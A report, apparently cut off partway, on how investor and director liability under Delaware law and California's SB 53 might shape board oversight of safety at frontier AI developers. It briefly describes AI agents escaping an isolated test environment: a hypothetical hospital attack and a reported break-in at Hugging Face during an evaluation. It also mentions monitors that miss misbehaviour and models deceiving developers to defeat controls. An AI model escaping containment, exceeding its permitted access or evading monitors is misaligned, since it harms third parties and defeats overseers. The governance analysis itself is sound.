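# Investor liability and board oversight of safety at frontier AI developers

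## Who owns, funds and governs frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training costs so much that a small group of people and organizations supplies most of the money and holds most of the power. They are founders whose shares carry extra votes, cloud and chip companies that invest in their own customers, a charitable foundation and a trust. Each developer answers to a board of directors, either its own or its parent company's, which can hire and dismiss the chief executive.

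When an AI system causes harm, the injured people will normally sue the developer. Investor and director liability concerns whether anyone can also make the people behind the company pay. If a director, or the executive who manages a backer's stake, knew that an AI accident could end in a lawsuit against her or her firm, she might press harder for safety by demanding a test, a delay or a reporting line to the board. She might also stay out of it, since whoever gives instructions is easier to blame afterwards. The law gives some support to both responses. Directors who ignore warnings about a central risk can breach their oversight duty, while an outside owner who takes no part in operations is usually safe from liability. The effect of liability on safety therefore depends heavily on which position the person holds.

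### Who holds power at each company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a commercial arm that capped its investors' profits. In October 2025, after almost a year of difficult talks with Microsoft, it dropped the cap and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. Although Microsoft holds slightly more shares, only the Foundation appoints the board. Pritchard (2026) uses this difference in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* to explain what each stake gives its holder.

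The details of the Foundation's control come largely from conditions Delaware's attorney general set before the restructuring closed. The Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' returns. These powers are strong on paper, but the two boards were nearly identical when the restructuring closed, so the people supervising the company were mostly supervising themselves. Delaware asked the Foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year.

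The Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A controller with a stake this large would lose heavily from an accident, and would also lose from a delayed product.

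Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has kept shrinking since the restructuring, as Ámbito notes, but their commercial tie has grown. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue, and OpenAI owed it another $7.2 billion at the quarter's end. OpenAI is still private, but as of 4 December 2026 it was preparing for a possible share offering in 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*.

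Anthropic, by contrast, now has public shareholders. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after the largest offering on record, which raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported. Buyers got very little say because control rests with two special shares that carry no claim on profits.

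Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It has not always used its power to elect directors. One of the four board seats it fills was vacant in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

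Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders, holds the other special share, the Class F share. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the three seats that the trust does not fill. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC votes the share, so no single founder controls the company. The founders' ordinary shares, as Financial Express lists them, total about 1.7 billion, including some options and shares under proxy. That is roughly 13 percent of the company, worth some $141 billion at the offer price. Unlike the founders, the trustees have no financial stake in whether the business succeeds.

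The share counts alone don't make clear who would prevail in a serious dispute between the trust and the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders, acting with employees, can overrule the trust, and judges the trust to be a good governance body but not an AI safety body. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the founders' share without payment. The board would then move to three-year staggered terms. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board currently has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

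Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside backers. After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon holds 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, all of it in Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon's stake would reach 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes into shares, but that Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Google had accepted a contractual cap of 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Competition law and accounting rules give large companies reasons to stay well short of control, so these limits may not be an attempt to avoid liability.

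At the other three developers, founders' votes settle most questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, treats Anthropic's share classes as derived from theirs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, has held about 60 percent of its votes in recent years while owning a far smaller share of its equity. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public on 12 June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*). Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Because SpaceX is a Texas corporation, Texas law, not Delaware law, sets the duties of its directors and of Musk as controller. Google DeepMind has no outside investors. It is a unit of Google, which Alphabet owns. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more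 than half of Alphabet's votes, though neither has a majority alone.

Some power over AI developers does not come from votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both weakened ordinary shareholders but did not restrain "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for scarce staff and suppliers of computing power who also hold a stake in future profits. Its main example is November 2023, when pressure from Microsoft and employees helped restore Sam Altman after OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed him. This single episode predates both OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing. But Anthropic does depend on its suppliers, having agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, figures that thezvi takes from reporting on the prospectus.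 A supplier on that scale can influence a company without holding any votes, though whether the law would then treat it as a controlling owner is a separate question.

### Four positions that the law treats differently

Most shareholders may vote in their own interest, but a controller, who can decide how the company acts, owes fiduciary duties to the company and its other shareholders in some matters. Since 2025, Delaware's corporate statute has recognised three ways to be a controller: holding a majority of the votes, having the right to choose a majority of the board, or having at least a third of the votes along with real managerial power. Anthropic's founders seem to meet the first test through a shared company, and Anthropic's trust the second. Microsoft holds at most 27 percent of OpenAI, so it falls below the one-third minimum regardless of its influence.

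A minority backer supplies money, computing power or technology but does not control the developer's decisions. It normally owes no duties to the other shareholders and risks only what it contributed. It can lose that protection if it takes part in the harmful conduct or knowingly helps someone else commit a wrong.

A funding round can turn an investor into a controlling stockholder. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture funds investing in start-ups usually receive preferred shares, board seats and vetoes over important decisions. They cite a 2018 Delaware case, *Carr v. New Enterprise Associates*, in which a fund's purchases took it above 65 percent of a start-up's stock and made it the controlling stockholder.

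A director whom an investor names is in a harder position than the investor. She owes duties to the company and all its shareholders, including the duty to oversee central risks, and the fund cannot order her to set them aside. Before its listing, Anthropic had one such director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, elected by the holders of voting preferred shares. Spark had invested $777 million, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimated Spark's stake at about $7 billion. If a director in that seat learned of a dangerous flaw the week before a profitable sale of shares, her duty to the company could conflict with the fund's interest.

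A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. An observer's obligations are set mostly by contract and do not ordinarily include a director's fiduciary duties. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024. Under Delaware's conditions, the chair of the Foundation's safety committee also observes meetings of OpenAI's company board. Observers may therefore know as much about a risk as any director while owing far fewer duties. That knowledge can still count against anyone whom a plaintiff later accuses of aiding wrongdoing.

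The table sets the companies against these positions as of early December 2026.

| Developer | Controller | Main minority backers | Directors and observers | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board and took 26% in October 2025 | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 and less since | The Foundation chooses the directors; the chair of its safety committee observes | Private; offering possible in 2027 |
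| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% of general votes; the trust, which elects four of seven directors | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, both in non-voting shares | Preferred investors elected one director before the listing | Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 60% of votes | Public shareholders | Zuckerberg chairs the board, and his votes can decide its elections | Public |
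| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | SpaceX's public shareholders | SpaceX's board sits above xAI | SpaceX public since 12 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Page and Brin together hold about half the votes | Alphabet's public shareholders | Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board | Alphabet public |

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof company

By default, limited liability protects all these owners. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they do not owe the company's debts, including any damages a court awards against it. If Amazon's Anthropic shares became worthless after an accident, Amazon would lose an investment worth well over $100 billion, but it would owe nothing more unless a court found some further ground for liability. The rule protects parent companies as well as individuals. If SpaceX keeps xAI in a separate subsidiary, the rule protects SpaceX's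 rocket business from xAI's liabilities, and it also protects SpaceX's own shareholders from SpaceX's liabilities.

Without limited liability, few people would buy a hundred shares in a company if they could lose their house over a disaster it caused, and public stock markets would hardly work. But when a company causes more harm than it can pay for, the people it harmed bear the rest of the loss.

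A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in assets and no insurance is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Three more months of testing would cost $400 million and cut the chance to half of 1 percent. The testing is worth it for society as a whole, because it removes $500 million of expected harm (half of 1 percent of $100 billion). But the company can never pay more than its $10 billion, so the testing reduces its own expected loss by only $50 million (half of 1 percent of $10 billion). If it looks only at its own costs, it will release the model now. It would need $80 billion in assets before the testing paid for itself. An investor that owns a fifth of the company has the same incentive, because its part of the testing cost is $80 million and its part of the savings is $10 million.

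Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. A company may be able to pay for one accident but not for a larger one. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and the offer price implied a value of about $1.1 trillion. Claimants who win can in principle reach the value of the whole business, so Anthropic could pay for an accident costing a few billion dollars. It might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, because the value of the business could collapse along with its reputation, and the injured might have to compete with suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised about $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion of it within twelve months, by The Tech Portal's figures. Anthropic also warned investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure, according to IBTimes Australia.

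A developer inside Alphabet or Meta is part of a richer company, so it could pay more in damages, but no company could pay in full for the worst accidents that people in the field discuss.

### Claims by shareholders and claims by the injured

If an AI agent disables a hospital's computer network and patients die, their families could sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product. They would have to prove that the developer was at fault or its product defective, and that this caused the deaths. The developer would pay them any damages from its own assets. If those ran out, the families would need a legal reason to hold the people behind the company liable. They might ask a court to pierce the veil, which means to disregard the company's separate legal status and make its owner pay. Or they might show direct participation, meaning that the owner itself took part in the harmful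 conduct.

The company's shareholders complain instead that the directors, or a controller, let the disaster happen and so cost the company money in settlements, fines and lost customers. Because the company suffered that loss, the shareholders bring a derivative suit on its behalf, and any money they recover goes to the company. The families have no part in the case and receive nothing from it directly.

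Damages in a derivative suit are based on what an accident cost the company, not on the total harm it caused. If the harm comes to $100 billion and the company can pay only $10 billion, the unpaid $90 billion is not part of the company's loss. The judgment-proof problem therefore extends to directors' duties. Bankruptcy is a partial exception, because the trustee takes over the company's claims against its former directors and the proceeds go to creditors, who may by then include the people injured.

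The two groups of plaintiffs also appear at different times. Anyone injured by a product can sue, whether the developer is public or private. A derivative suit needs a shareholder willing to bring it, and the shareholders of a private company like OpenAI are mostly insiders, employees and business partners. Anthropic gained many outside shareholders in one morning in November. This also made possible a different kind of claim, by investors who say the company misled them when they bought shares.

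Public benefit status gives people harmed by a company less protection than the name suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. However, Delaware's statute gives those people no right to sue over how the directors weigh those interests. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can bring that suit.

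## What directors must oversee, and what they pay if they fail

Shareholders who believe that a board let a disaster happen usually bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case about Caremark International. The health-care company had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals, and its shareholders sued the directors for not noticing. William Allen, the Delaware judge, thought the suit would probably have failed at trial and approved a modest settlement. But he also wrote that directors have a duty to try in good faith to set up a reporting system through which they learn whether the company is obeying the law. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a commentary on the latest Boeing ruling, repeats the remark.

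### Two ways to fail, and why both require bad faith

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court settled that directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it (Beresford Booth, *What Is A Caremark Claim?*, 2026). The second form of the claim usually depends on "red flags", which are warnings that the directors received and knowingly ignored.

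Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, because the court treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care. Most public companies have an exculpation clause in their charters, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness but cannot free them from paying for disloyalty. If oversight were only a matter of care, a plaintiff could prove terrible neglect and still collect nothing. Because oversight falls under loyalty, the clause does not block damages, but the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

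Even gross negligence falls short of that, Zurn (2026) held in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, although Delaware company law defines it as something close to recklessness. A director who skims a safety report and misses the paragraph about a containment failure has been careless, while one who reads the paragraph, understands that the company is breaking the law and lets the violation continue until after a product launch has been disloyal. An outsider will struggle to tell the two apart because both sat through the same meeting and said nothing.

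### How a suit gets past the first motion

The shareholder's first step is to ask the company for records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute. Since amendments in 2025, shareholders can mostly get only formal material, such as board minutes and the papers directors received. They usually can't get emails if the company has kept proper minutes. The plaintiffs in the latest Boeing case also wanted documents Boeing had already handed over in a related federal suit. Zurn refused and limited them to the section 220 records, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*. So plaintiffs have to make a case about what directors were thinking largely from minutes the company wrote.

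The next obstacle is the board, which normally decides whether a company sues anyone. A shareholder can sue without the board's consent only by showing that asking for it would be futile. The court asks whether each director gained personally from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or depends on someone who meets either condition. The suit can proceed if the answer is yes for at least half the board. The shareholder has to support each yes with specific facts before taking any testimony.

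In *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026) applied this test to eXp World, a property brokerage with a six-member board. The plaintiff needed three directors, and the defendants conceded one, the founder and chief executive. McCormick added a director who depended on the founder because he worked as an agent in the company's network, and another who faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

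A full Anthropic board has seven members, so a plaintiff there would need to show that four of them could not judge the claim fairly. The court looks at the directors in office when the suit begins. If Anthropic's trust replaced its four directors after an accident but before anyone sued, the plaintiff would have to explain why new directors who had nothing to do with the accident could not be fair. Plaintiffs must also have owned shares at the time of the wrong and kept them since. Members of the public who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 therefore can't bring a derivative suit over something its board ignored that summer.

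A claim that gets through all this may still not reach trial, because the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate it and ask the court to dismiss it.

### What separated the claims that survived from those that failed

The easiest claim to plead is that the board had no oversight system at all. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. Blue Bell had only one product, so few risks were more central to it than food safety. Yet the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to report on the subject. Managers were receiving positive tests for listeria while the board's minutes recorded no discussion of it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed without evidence that the directors had received a specific warning and ignored it.

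Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and did not act after the first crash. The settlement of the case against the directors included $237.5 million, a new safety committee, new reporting duties and a promise that at least three directors would have relevant expertise.

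Once a board has a reporting system, disputes turn to how it responded to the information it received. McDonald's and eXp World both involved sexual misconduct at work but had different outcomes. At McDonald's, the head of human resources allegedly tolerated harassment and committed it himself. A 2023 ruling confirmed that officers also owe oversight duties, within their own areas. But the directors had acted within a month of the warnings. They changed the harassment policy, brought in outside experts, and set up a hotline and new training. The court found no bad faith on their part. The board could therefore judge the claims impartially, so the claim against the officer failed too.

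At eXp World, according to the complaint, two top recruiters and others drugged and assaulted agents at company events for years. One director reported what victims had told her and relayed outside lawyers' advice to hire an independent investigator. The rest of the board chose an inquiry led by insiders, adopted none of her recommendations and did not renominate her. The company suspended one recruiter only in February 2023, the day after victims sued the company. It had dropped the other in 2020 but kept paying him. McCormick found these responses weak enough to support an inference of bad faith. At this stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, and no court has yet found that they are.

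The directors pointed out that the minutes recorded none of the early reports, but McCormick thought it reasonable to infer that someone had told the board anyway. At Blue Bell, gaps in the minutes had also counted against the directors, so a board can't protect itself just by keeping a subject off the agenda.

The second Boeing suit then tested how much a working system protects directors. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the result. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it fails again after promising reforms. Ninety-five pages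 of their complaint cover reports that the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts, stray debris, missing tools and poor record-keeping.

Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the suit in August 2026. Under her test, a red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or otherwise heading for serious harm, and the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The red flag also has to resemble what later went wrong. Reports of debris inside aircraft were unrelated to the missing bolts. Boeing's board had heard that the Federal Aviation Administration had opened compliance actions, but the plaintiffs couldn't show that the board knew any of them concerned records of removed parts.

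The harder part of the ruling concerns "stamping", in which workers certify a manufacturing step they haven't done properly. Boeing's 2023 compliance report rated the wider category a high-priority risk. Directors learned from the report that the rate of violations had stayed steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers were working on the problem and reporting back. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. So the reforms from the first settlement produced much of the evidence that defeated the second suit.

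| Case | What the board had | What it did about warnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marchand* (2019) | No committee or reporting process for food safety | No recorded discussion | Claim proceeded |
| Boeing (2021) | No committee or regular reports on aircraft safety | No action after the first crash | Claim proceeded, then settled |
| McDonald's (2023) | Reports of harassment | New policy, hotline and training | Dismissed |
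| eXp World (January 2026) | Victims' reports and outside lawyers' advice | An inquiry led by insiders, no policy changed | Claim proceeded |
| Boeing (August 2026) | Safety committee and regular reports | Corrective plans, with mixed results | Dismissed |

Lawyers disagree about how much the last case changed. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, write that it appears to reduce directors' and officers' exposure. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) says the decision confirms an already high bar for liability, and uses it to advise boards to assign responsibility for the central risks, make sure that problems reach the board, and record what the board does about them. Debevoise's reading seems more accurate, because the result fits McDonald's and most of the earlier dismissals,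 where the courts also refused to judge whether a sincere response was good enough.

One can fairly object that a board can now protect itself with reports and plans that don't work. Zurn answers that the plaintiffs' approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, giving directors a reason to ask for less of it. That danger is real, and on this point the law gives directors a weak incentive in the right direction, since finding out about a problem is safe for them as long as they respond.

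### A developer whose agents escape a test

A developer might test an AI agent's hacking ability on computers that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agent finds a way out and disables a hospital's network. (In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation.) Settlements and lost business cost the developer $5 billion, and a shareholder sues the directors for that amount.

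If a board had no safety committee and no schedule of safety reports, a case against it would resemble Blue Bell. A company that sells little except AI models would struggle to argue that controlling them was a side issue. Plaintiffs would need to argue more to show that it was central at Alphabet and Meta, which also have large advertising businesses. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees of some kind, so a claim that they had no oversight system at all would probably fail.

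Suppose instead that the board had received quarterly reports that graded each containment failure and described a repair plan, but the failures continued at about the same rate. After the door-plug ruling, the directors would probably win. Their argument would be even stronger if the earlier reports had been about chatbots giving dangerous advice, which is a different kind of failure from an agent breaking out of its test environment.

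The shareholder's case is much stronger if there was an earlier escape by the same route. Perhaps the security chief told the board in March that the isolation didn't work and asked it to stop the tests. The directors thanked her, let the tests continue because a launch depended on them, and never returned to the subject. The hospital attack came in June. The shareholder could then point to a specific warning that closely matched the harm and that the board didn't act on. The directors would still say that they had weighed a delay against a risk, as boards are supposed to do. The shareholder would therefore also want to allege that they knew the company was breaking the law.

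AI systems may do some of the monitoring, which complicates what counts as a warning. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera considers companies that use AI to detect misconduct. He argues that a board cannot consciously ignore an alert that never appears, but that evidence that the detector is failing can itself be a red flag. The same reasoning applies to developers that use one model to watch another. If the monitor reported no suspicious behaviour for six months while outside researchers kept finding some, a director who had seen both sets of results should have asked why. Matera adds that directors may rely on experts and needn't understand the models themselves, provided that they periodically reconsider whether that reliance still makes sense.

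### Why a broken statute is easier to plead

Delaware's courts separate business risk from legal compliance. A board may enter a dangerous market, hire quickly or release a product early, and judges will not second-guess the decision just because it turned out badly. But a board may not break the law, even for profit. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling on the difference: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." She also cites a 2022 decision in which the court said that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though it could imagine an extreme case that would.

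This gave AI developers' boards wide discretion while few laws dealt with the safety of frontier models. A decision to cut a month of testing was a business risk. The developer might be liable to people whom the model injured, but many lawful businesses injure people and pay damages. Hacking laws may not apply, because they generally require intent, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the agent to break in anywhere.

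California's SB 53 changed this in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but injured people cannot sue under it.

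A less noticed part of SB 53 may matter more to directors. It requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report them internally, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Blue Bell's managers didn't tell the board about the bad tests, but the law now requires that such warnings reach the board of a large AI developer. A director there who says she never heard of one will have to explain why.

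New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no board could have ignored a breach of it. The final version resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier draft would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature dropped that ban, but it would have given shareholders a much more direct claim than any duty to publish or report.

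Some duties are more useful to a plaintiff than others, because the breach must have caused the company's loss. If the board agreed to file the report of the March escape late, that would be a knowing violation, but it didn't cause the hospital attack, so the loss it caused might be little more than the fine. If the framework promised to suspend tests after a containment failure and the board knowingly let them continue, that breach is much more closely connected to the attack, and the plaintiff could argue that the damages should include the $5 billion.

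Not every escape would break these laws, though. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody would count mainly if the model had deceived its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law makes it easier to hold directors to a strong framework but does much less about a weak one. The company writes the framework itself, and because its promises are now binding, a cautious lawyer will write fewer and vaguer ones. The developer can also revise the document later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

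### The suits over AI so far

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026). The Boeing ruling in August affects how a court would handle such a claim, but it was about aircraft.

A suit filed against Alphabet's board in a California federal court in November 2026 may produce an earlier answer. The plaintiff alleges that the directors ignored warnings that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voice recordings (Eslinger, 2026). The alleged loss is the cost of the copyright and biometric lawsuits that followed, and none of the allegations concern the models' safety.

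Still, the Delaware rulings would lead one to expect this kind of case. Copyright and biometric privacy are covered by statute, the lawsuits themselves can serve as warnings to the board, and they have already cost the company money. Someone suing over a reckless release would first have to find a comparable statute, warning and financial loss. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law should govern its directors' duties even in California, and the plaintiff will still have to show that half the board can't judge the claim impartially.

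Boards elsewhere may face different rules. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and Washington's courts have not decided whether the oversight claim exists there. Beresford Booth notes that in December 2025 an appeals court avoided the question in a suit against Starbucks' directors and dismissed the case because the shareholders hadn't shown that a request to the board would be futile. If Microsoft's shareholders wanted to sue its directors for ignoring dangers at OpenAI, they would also have to persuade a court that Washington law allows the claim.

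### Who can sue, and for whose benefit

Shareholders can bring an oversight claim even if the company is private, as Blue Bell was. At OpenAI, though, the Foundation may be reluctant to sue directors it chose, and Microsoft may be reluctant to sue a large customer. Employees with shares could sue, at some risk to their careers. The Foundation's own directors are harder to sue, because a charity has no shareholders and the power to sue them lies mainly with the attorney general.

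Public benefit status adds a second possible but weak claim, over how directors balance profit against the other interests. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporate statute, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A choice between an early release and another month of testing would nearly always meet that standard. If a director without a conflict of interest fails to meet it, the failure does not count as bad faith for purposes of exculpation or indemnity unless the charter provides otherwise, so the usual exculpation clause would protect her from damages.

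Under section 367, shareholders suing to enforce the balancing duty must together hold 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of shares, if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2 percent, worth almost $11 billion at the value implied by the Foundation's holding at the end of 2025. The threshold applies only to these suits. A shareholder with a single share could presumably still plead an ordinary oversight claim, and would usually be better off doing so.

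Texas law could be harsher for shareholders of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the shares, for bringing a derivative suit. At SpaceX's listing value, a 3 percent stake would be worth about $53 billion.

Any money recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company, not to the people injured. McCormick compares such a suit to indemnification because it moves a loss from the company to the disloyal person who caused it. She accepts that the threat of these suits encourages companies to obey the law, which helps the communities the law protects. But she calls that a side effect and says that reducing harm to outsiders "is not the purpose of a derivative suit". If the hospital's patients sue at the same time, the court may pause the shareholders' case until the patients' case is over, because nobody will know what the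 accident cost the company until then.

In the first Boeing settlement, the company recovered $237.5 million from the shareholders' case, among the largest settlements that any such suit had produced. Boeing had agreed with prosecutors to pay about ten times as much over the two crashes, including a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. The crashes cost Boeing and its investors far more than that agreement did.

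### Who pays in the end

A director who loses an oversight case is in principle liable for the whole loss she caused, but she is very unlikely to pay any of it.

Exculpation removes the claims for carelessness. Delaware has let companies protect directors this way since 1986. Since 2022 it has also let them protect senior officers, but only in suits that shareholders bring for their own losses. (Controllers have had similar protection since 2025.) An officer can therefore still owe damages for gross negligence in a derivative suit. A developer's head of security is in principle more exposed than the directors who supervise her, although an impartial board can decline to pursue the claim, as at McDonald's.

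Indemnity is the company's promise to cover its directors' costs. When an outsider sues a director who acted in good faith, the company can pay her lawyers and any damages. In a derivative suit, Delaware law lets the company pay her legal expenses but not the judgment or settlement, because that money is owed to the company itself.

Insurance covers much of what indemnity can't. Companies buy directors' and officers' policies, which usually include "Side A" coverage that pays directors directly when the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to pay. Delaware expressly allows companies to insure directors even against liabilities the company could not indemnify. Boeing's insurers, not its directors, funded the 2021 settlement.

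These policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which seems to include bad faith, but the exclusion normally applies only after a court's final finding of such wrongdoing. If the case settles first, the insurer pays. This gives both sides a strong reason to settle. Suppose the directors of the company that paid $5 billion over the hospital attack have $300 million of insurance. If the shareholder's lawyers proved bad faith at trial, they might lose access to that insurance and have to collect from a few individuals. A $250 million settlement is safer for both sides. The directors pay nothing, and no judge decides whether they acted in bad faith.

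*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found thirteen cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors who were not also managers, paid from their own pockets. The best known were Enron, whose outside directors paid $13 million, and WorldCom, whose outside directors paid $24.75 million, both after accounting frauds. The count included securities claims and other suits, so fewer than thirteen were oversight cases.

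Nobody seems to have repeated the count on the same scale, and settlements have grown since. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million in 2020. In 2025 Meta's directors and officers settled for $190 million over claims that they had let Facebook violate a federal privacy order. Directors don't necessarily pay large settlements themselves. The clearest recent case in which they gave up a lot was at Tesla, whose directors agreed in 2023 to return about $735 million in cash and stock, but that suit was about how much they had paid themselves, not about safety.

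Black and his colleagues also wrote that outside directors are most likely to pay when the company is insolvent, the insurance doesn't cover the claim, and the case against them is strong. An AI catastrophe could create all three conditions. A developer with one main business might collapse after a serious accident, and lawyers' fees and investors' claims might use up the insurance. A bankruptcy trustee would then have good reason to pursue the directors personally. The directors could still pay only a tiny fraction of a $100 billion loss, and founders who hold most of their wealth in the company's shares might have little left to collect.

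Insurers have also begun to write exclusions for AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted one for directors' and officers' policies that removes cover for claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI, including claims that a company's AI policies or training were inadequate. A manufacturer that uses a chatbot for customer service might still have a useful policy with this exclusion, but it would remove cover for nearly everything a frontier AI developer's directors might want to insure. If insurers insisted on such terms, the developer could look for a specialist policy or set up its own insurance company, which Delaware has allowed for this purpose since 2022. Directors covered by that company would depend on how much money the developer had put into it before the accident.

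## The duties of controlling shareholders, and liability for aiding a breach

A director who knowingly ignores a safety warning can owe the company damages. A shareholder who put her on the board usually owes nothing, even if he heard the same warning. This is because, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the charter gives that job to someone else. Shareholders may vote as they like, sell, or do nothing.

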